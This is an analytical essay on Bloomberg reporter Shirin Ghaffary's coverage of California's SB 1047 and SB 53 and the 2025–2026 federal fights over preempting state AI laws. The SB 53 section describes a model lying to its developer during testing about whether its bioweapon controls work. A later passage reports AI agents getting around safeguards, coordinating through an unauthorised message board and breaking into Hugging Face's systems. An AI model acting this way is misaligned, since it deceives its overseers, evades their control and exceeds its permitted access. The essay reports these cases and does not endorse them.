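Unlike the interviews, Ghaffary's news reports lean toward the bill's opponents or toward neither side. Her 21 August story mostly gave OpenAI's case against the bill, while her report on the Assembly vote set out both sides. Her coverage as a whole identified the bill's opponents and reported their fear that it would hurt innovation, so it does not read as a campaign for SB 1047.

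The imbalance is more in who had room to explain their reasoning. Two researchers who feared catastrophic risks explained theirs at length, while the opponents in Ghaffary's coverage were mainly companies, politicians and investors with short statements. Among the opponents, she reported OpenAI's case most fully, but OpenAI argued about whether California or the federal government should regulate AI and didn't address the bill's provisions. An interview with Li or Ng would have given Bloomberg's readers the more technical objection, about liability for models that anyone can download and change.

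Unlike a news report, an interview lets a person build an argument over several answers. The interviewer can also press on a weak point, such as Bengio's remark about homework, that would go unchallenged in an opinion piece. But nobody on the other side gets to reply. When Semafor quoted Hendrycks in June, it also quoted Dylan Hoffman of the trade group TechNet, who said companies would struggle to comply because AI's harms are hard to foresee. The same article mentioned Hendrycks's role at xAI and his nonprofit's largest donor. Interviews are also often condensed and edited before publication, as TIME said it had done with its Bengio conversation, so readers can't tell what was cut.

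Hendrycks debated opponents of SB 1047 that September in an hour-long event listed on the Carnegie Endowment's *Dan Hendrycks* page. Two speakers on each side argued over whether the bill, as it then stood, would do more good than harm.

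## After the veto: SB 53 and the push to override state AI laws

In July 2025, Ghaffary reported that Wiener was trying again with SB 53, which he had amended to make AI companies publish their safety policies. He had left out SB 1047's liability provision. Bloomberg Law carries a copy of the story, *California Lawmaker Pushes AI Firms to Release Safety Policies* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. In a post on the signing, Ghaffary noted "much less industry pushback" and gave the law's revenue threshold as $500 million.

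The July story described SB 1047 as a bill that would have held large companies liable for harm caused by their technology. That is broadly right, though only a developer that had breached its duties would have been liable. SB 53 sets no standard of care, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, states that the bill creates no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. A company breaks SB 53 if it fails to publish a safety plan or ignores the one it published, but releasing a dangerous model doesn't in itself break the law.

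### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a powerful new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models that only its own staff use. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days and may not punish employees who reveal catastrophic risks.

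The incidents developers must report include a model deceiving them in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. For example, a model might lie during testing about how well the controls meant to stop it from helping anyone build a bioweapon are working. Wiener's office called this requirement a world first.

The $500 million figure in Ghaffary's post is correct, but it applies only to the law's heaviest duties. The statute defines a "frontier developer" as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to publish a framework, and only they face civil penalties. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report with each new model and tell the state about critical incidents.

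Legislators settled this arrangement late. A floor analysis by the California Legislature (2025) describes the 2 September text as applying to developers that pass both the computing and revenue tests. Its analysis of the 5 September text (California Legislature, 2025) refers more broadly to developers of the most advanced and costly systems. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, simplified the result much as Ghaffary did, describing both the frameworks and the incident reports as requirements for companies above $500 million in revenue. The simplification matters mainly for well-funded start-ups, which can train a very large model years before they earn that much.

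Newsom's first objection to SB 1047, that it covered only the largest models, also applies to SB 53. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and reserves its penalties for companies with high revenue. The state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on adjusting the scope but can't adjust it itself. Newsom therefore seems to have cared less about which models a law covered than about what it required of their developers.

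The bill also became weaker between Ghaffary's July story and the signing. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that a week after the story, an Assembly committee added mandatory outside audits and approved the bill 9 to 0. The final law does not require audits. The San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators also cut the maximum fine for the worst events, those that injure or kill 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, from $10 million to $1 million. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $100 million to train could have been fined $10 million for a first violation.

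Ghaffary's example of a critical incident, the theft of sensitive technical details, is also out of date. In the final text, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A reader relying on the July story would think companies had to report any serious theft to the state.

### How much the industry objected

Ghaffary's remark about pushback holds up best for Anthropic. In 2024 the company gave SB 1047 only guarded support. On 8 September 2025, Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 outright and encouraged California to pass it. The company preferred federal rules, but wrote that advances in AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". It welcomed SB 53's use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it saw in SB 1047.

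Anthropic already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models, so the law would require little change from the company. Anthropic argued that without a legal duty, competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure. Bengio had made a similar case for SB 1047. The argument is sound even though it suits Anthropic, because a voluntary practice is easiest to drop after a rival has dropped it. Anthropic also wanted more than the bill offered, including more detail about tests and authority for regulators to update the rules.

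Fortune (2025) described Anthropic as the only major AI lab to back SB 53. Bloomberg Law's July report mentioned renewed objections from the tech industry. Wiener was still negotiating with tech opponents in late August, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). Two weeks later, the privacy committee held another hearing because members had substantially amended the bill on the Assembly floor. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025) records that the committee's chair set aside time for two opposing witnesses.

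So "much less" is fair, since by the San Francisco Public Press's count, 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition to SB 1047. The industry had not necessarily changed its mind, though, because Wiener had dropped the provisions companies fought hardest, and Newsom's own experts had made a new bill easier to accept. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* observed that the group Newsom convened after the veto, whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, mostly recommended policies like those he had just rejected. The group did not seriously discuss legal liability.

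The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), but that was before Wiener added the transparency duties. The bill then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster called CalCompute, so the vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

By the time Ghaffary wrote about SB 53, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, had already asked the White House for protection from state laws of this kind.

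### What OpenAI asked of two administrations

Ghaffary had reported an earlier approach by OpenAI to the White House in September 2024, while SB 1047 was on Newsom's desk. According to Ghaffary's *OpenAI pitched White House on need of massive 5GW data center buildout*, OpenAI wanted the Biden administration to support data centres that would each use 5 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five nuclear reactors or enough for almost 3 million homes. After Altman and other tech leaders attended a White House meeting, OpenAI gave officials a document on the economic and security benefits of building such centres in several states.

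In the document, OpenAI predicted tens of thousands of new jobs, a larger economy and a continued American lead in AI. It said the country would need policies to support more data centre capacity. Altman had spent much of the year seeking investors around the world to fund the construction, and wanted the US government's approval. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was working to strengthen American AI infrastructure, which it considered critical to keeping the country at the forefront of innovation.

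The document gave no number of sites. Joe Dominguez, Constellation Energy's chief executive, told Bloomberg he had heard that Altman was talking about five to seven. Those would need 25 to 35 gigawatts, while all the nuclear plants in the United States had a combined capacity of 96 gigawatts. Dominguez did not think the plan was feasible, and certainly not in time to matter for national security. His doubts carry some weight because he stood to gain from the demand. Constellation had agreed the week before to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to supply Microsoft.

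John Ketchum, who runs the clean-energy company NextEra, had said in June that some tech companies were asking for 5-gigawatt sites. He thought finding a site that size would take work, though some places could fit 1 gigawatt. Ghaffary also reported that projects across the country faced long waits for grid connections, permit delays, and shortages of parts and labour.

This story is better sourced than the one about OpenAI's paused office talks. Bloomberg had seen the document, and Dominguez spoke under his own name. Ghaffary relied on an unnamed person only for the detail that OpenAI meant to concentrate on one data centre before expanding.

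The Biden administration also reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported on 29 August, the day after the Assembly vote on SB 1047, that both companies would give the US AI Safety Institute early access to major new models. The agreements allowed federal experts to test models, but they were voluntary.

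In March 2025, after Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI and asked for ideas for his own plan, OpenAI proposed trading this kind of access for protection from state law. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, sent the proposal to the White House. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) reported that companies sharing their models with the federal government would receive liability protections, including "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security". The story has no byline, so it can't be credited to Ghaffary.

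Lehane told the reporter that part of the incentive should be that "you don’t have to go through the state stuff", which he thought would be much worse than federal oversight. His proposal kept Kwon's 2024 argument about federal expertise but made federal oversight optional. Only companies that shared their models would have been exempt from state law, and they would have owed no federal safety duty in its place.

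### Congress refuses to override the states

Federal preemption means that federal law overrides state law, and Congress can do it without passing any rules of its own. House Republicans tried that first, putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill with White House support.

The moratorium became narrower as it moved through the Senate. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, says the moratorium's backers renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws and cut it to five years. They also tied it to new federal broadband money, so only states that accepted the money would have had to comply. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The institute judged that the provision would have virtually eliminated state laws aimed at AI and replaced them "with nothing".

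Fewer senators opposed preemption than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear he had lost, and in December he stood beside Trump at the signing of an order with much the same aim. Still, the vote left California free to regulate AI, and Ghaffary's story on SB 53 appeared about a week after it.

Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium, calling it "too blunt". Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported that this angered White House staff working on AI, who also complained about Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. The quarrel became public in October, after Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, criticised people who pretended that AI could not threaten humanity. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that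 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, responded on X by accusing the company of seeking regulation for its own advantage. He called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups.

SB 53 gives little support to either part of that charge. Anthropic endorsed the bill only days before it passed, and hundreds of AI bills were already pending in the states when OpenAI wrote to the White House in March. The law also exempts start-ups from its heaviest duties. Sacks had better grounds for linking Anthropic to California. 404 Media quoted him as saying the real issue was Anthropic's agenda to bring in AI regulation "through Blue states like California", and the company had opposed the moratorium and then backed SB 53.

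In a Bloomberg interview quoted in eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation*, Clark responded by asking whether Sacks had published any approach to federal regulation, since Sacks was saying the country needed one. Amodei was more conciliatory. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) reported that he stressed how much Anthropic and the administration agreed on. Ghaffary has no confirmed byline on the dispute or on any of the preemption attempts.

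The next attempt came in November. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reported that House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump backed the idea the next day, demanding a single federal standard in place of "a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". The plan failed, and on 11 December he signed an executive order instead.

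According to the Washington Legal Foundation, or WLF (2026), the order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president can't repeal state laws by order, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and asked his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress.

### The framework of March 2026 and the states' answer

The White House published its framework on 20 March 2026, five months after Clark's question. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits, override state laws on their liability and avoid creating a new agency to write rules. The tech industry praised the framework. Kwon had wanted federal bodies to manage catastrophic risks, but the framework did more to limit how states could address those risks than to assign them to a federal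 body.

State lawmakers objected at once. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) noted that the plan put Washington in conflict with Republican as well as Democratic states. That helps explain why preemption has been so hard to pass, even though one party controls the White House and Congress.

Members of Congress then proposed federal rules to take the place of state law. Bloomberg Law's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* described an April bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would require companies building the largest models to disclose more about how they made them. Companies had asked for one federal transparency rule to replace several state ones. In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, one of the Democrats who had questioned Altman about whistleblowers in 2024, released a draft of the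 Great American AI Act. It combined preemption of state laws with a national regulatory framework. WLF argued that only a bipartisan compromise like this could succeed.

By December 2026, Congress had not passed one, but the states had kept legislating. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that lawmakers whose broad bills had been vetoed were returning with narrower ones, as Wiener had done. New York and Illinois joined California in passing laws on the most advanced models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies face more than one state law, as Kwon had warned, but the laws on frontier models are similar.

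The legislators who wrote the three laws want to go further. In September, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* announced that Wiener, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois were urging AI companies to agree to pace development until safety research caught up, with independent checks. They were responding to reports that OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face's systems. SB 53 can require a company to report an incident, but it doesn't give California the power to slow the company down.

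Both sides have also put money into elections. The super PAC Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, supports candidates who want federal policy instead of state-by-state rules, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026). In July, it had $31 million ready for the midterms. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that advocates AI safety.

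### Federal control without a federal law

While Congress stalled, the Trump administration began to intervene in individual releases. On 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to voluntarily share their most advanced models for government review before release. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026) reported that Altman was due at the White House the next day with his own ideas for cooperation.

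Other steps that month were less voluntary. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to seek approval before letting any foreign national use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that Trump praised the company's quick response. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. Semafor saw these steps as a shift from a hands-off policy to intervention, and quoted Politico, which called the result an "open-ended and confusing regulatory landscape".

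The administration had already shown that it could hurt a company without an AI statute. In February, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Seth Fiegerman, Rachel Metz and Rebecca Torrence, not Ghaffary, wrote Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business* (2026).

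None of this resembles the predictable national framework that Kwon had contrasted with a patchwork of state laws. Under SB 53, a company knows in advance what it must publish and when, but in June 2026 it could learn what the federal government required only by negotiating with officials shortly before a release. Kwon's argument about expertise was stronger, since federal officials can examine a model's dangers before its public release and SB 53 gives California no such role.

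OpenAI has adapted to the new arrangement. In July, Ghaffary's Bloomberg colleague Smillie (2026) reported in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* that Altman did not say what the changes were, so outsiders can't judge whether the review made the model safer. In September, OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its cyber capabilities. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that Altman called the federal review a "productive process" and that officials could have access to some models for up to 30 days before release.

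In March 2025, OpenAI offered the government access to its models in return for relief from state rules on frontier models. Eighteen months later, it was providing access but had not received the relief. Ghaffary was covering other matters that summer, such as OpenAI's confidential filing for a stock-market listing. Fortune republished that story six days after Trump's June order.
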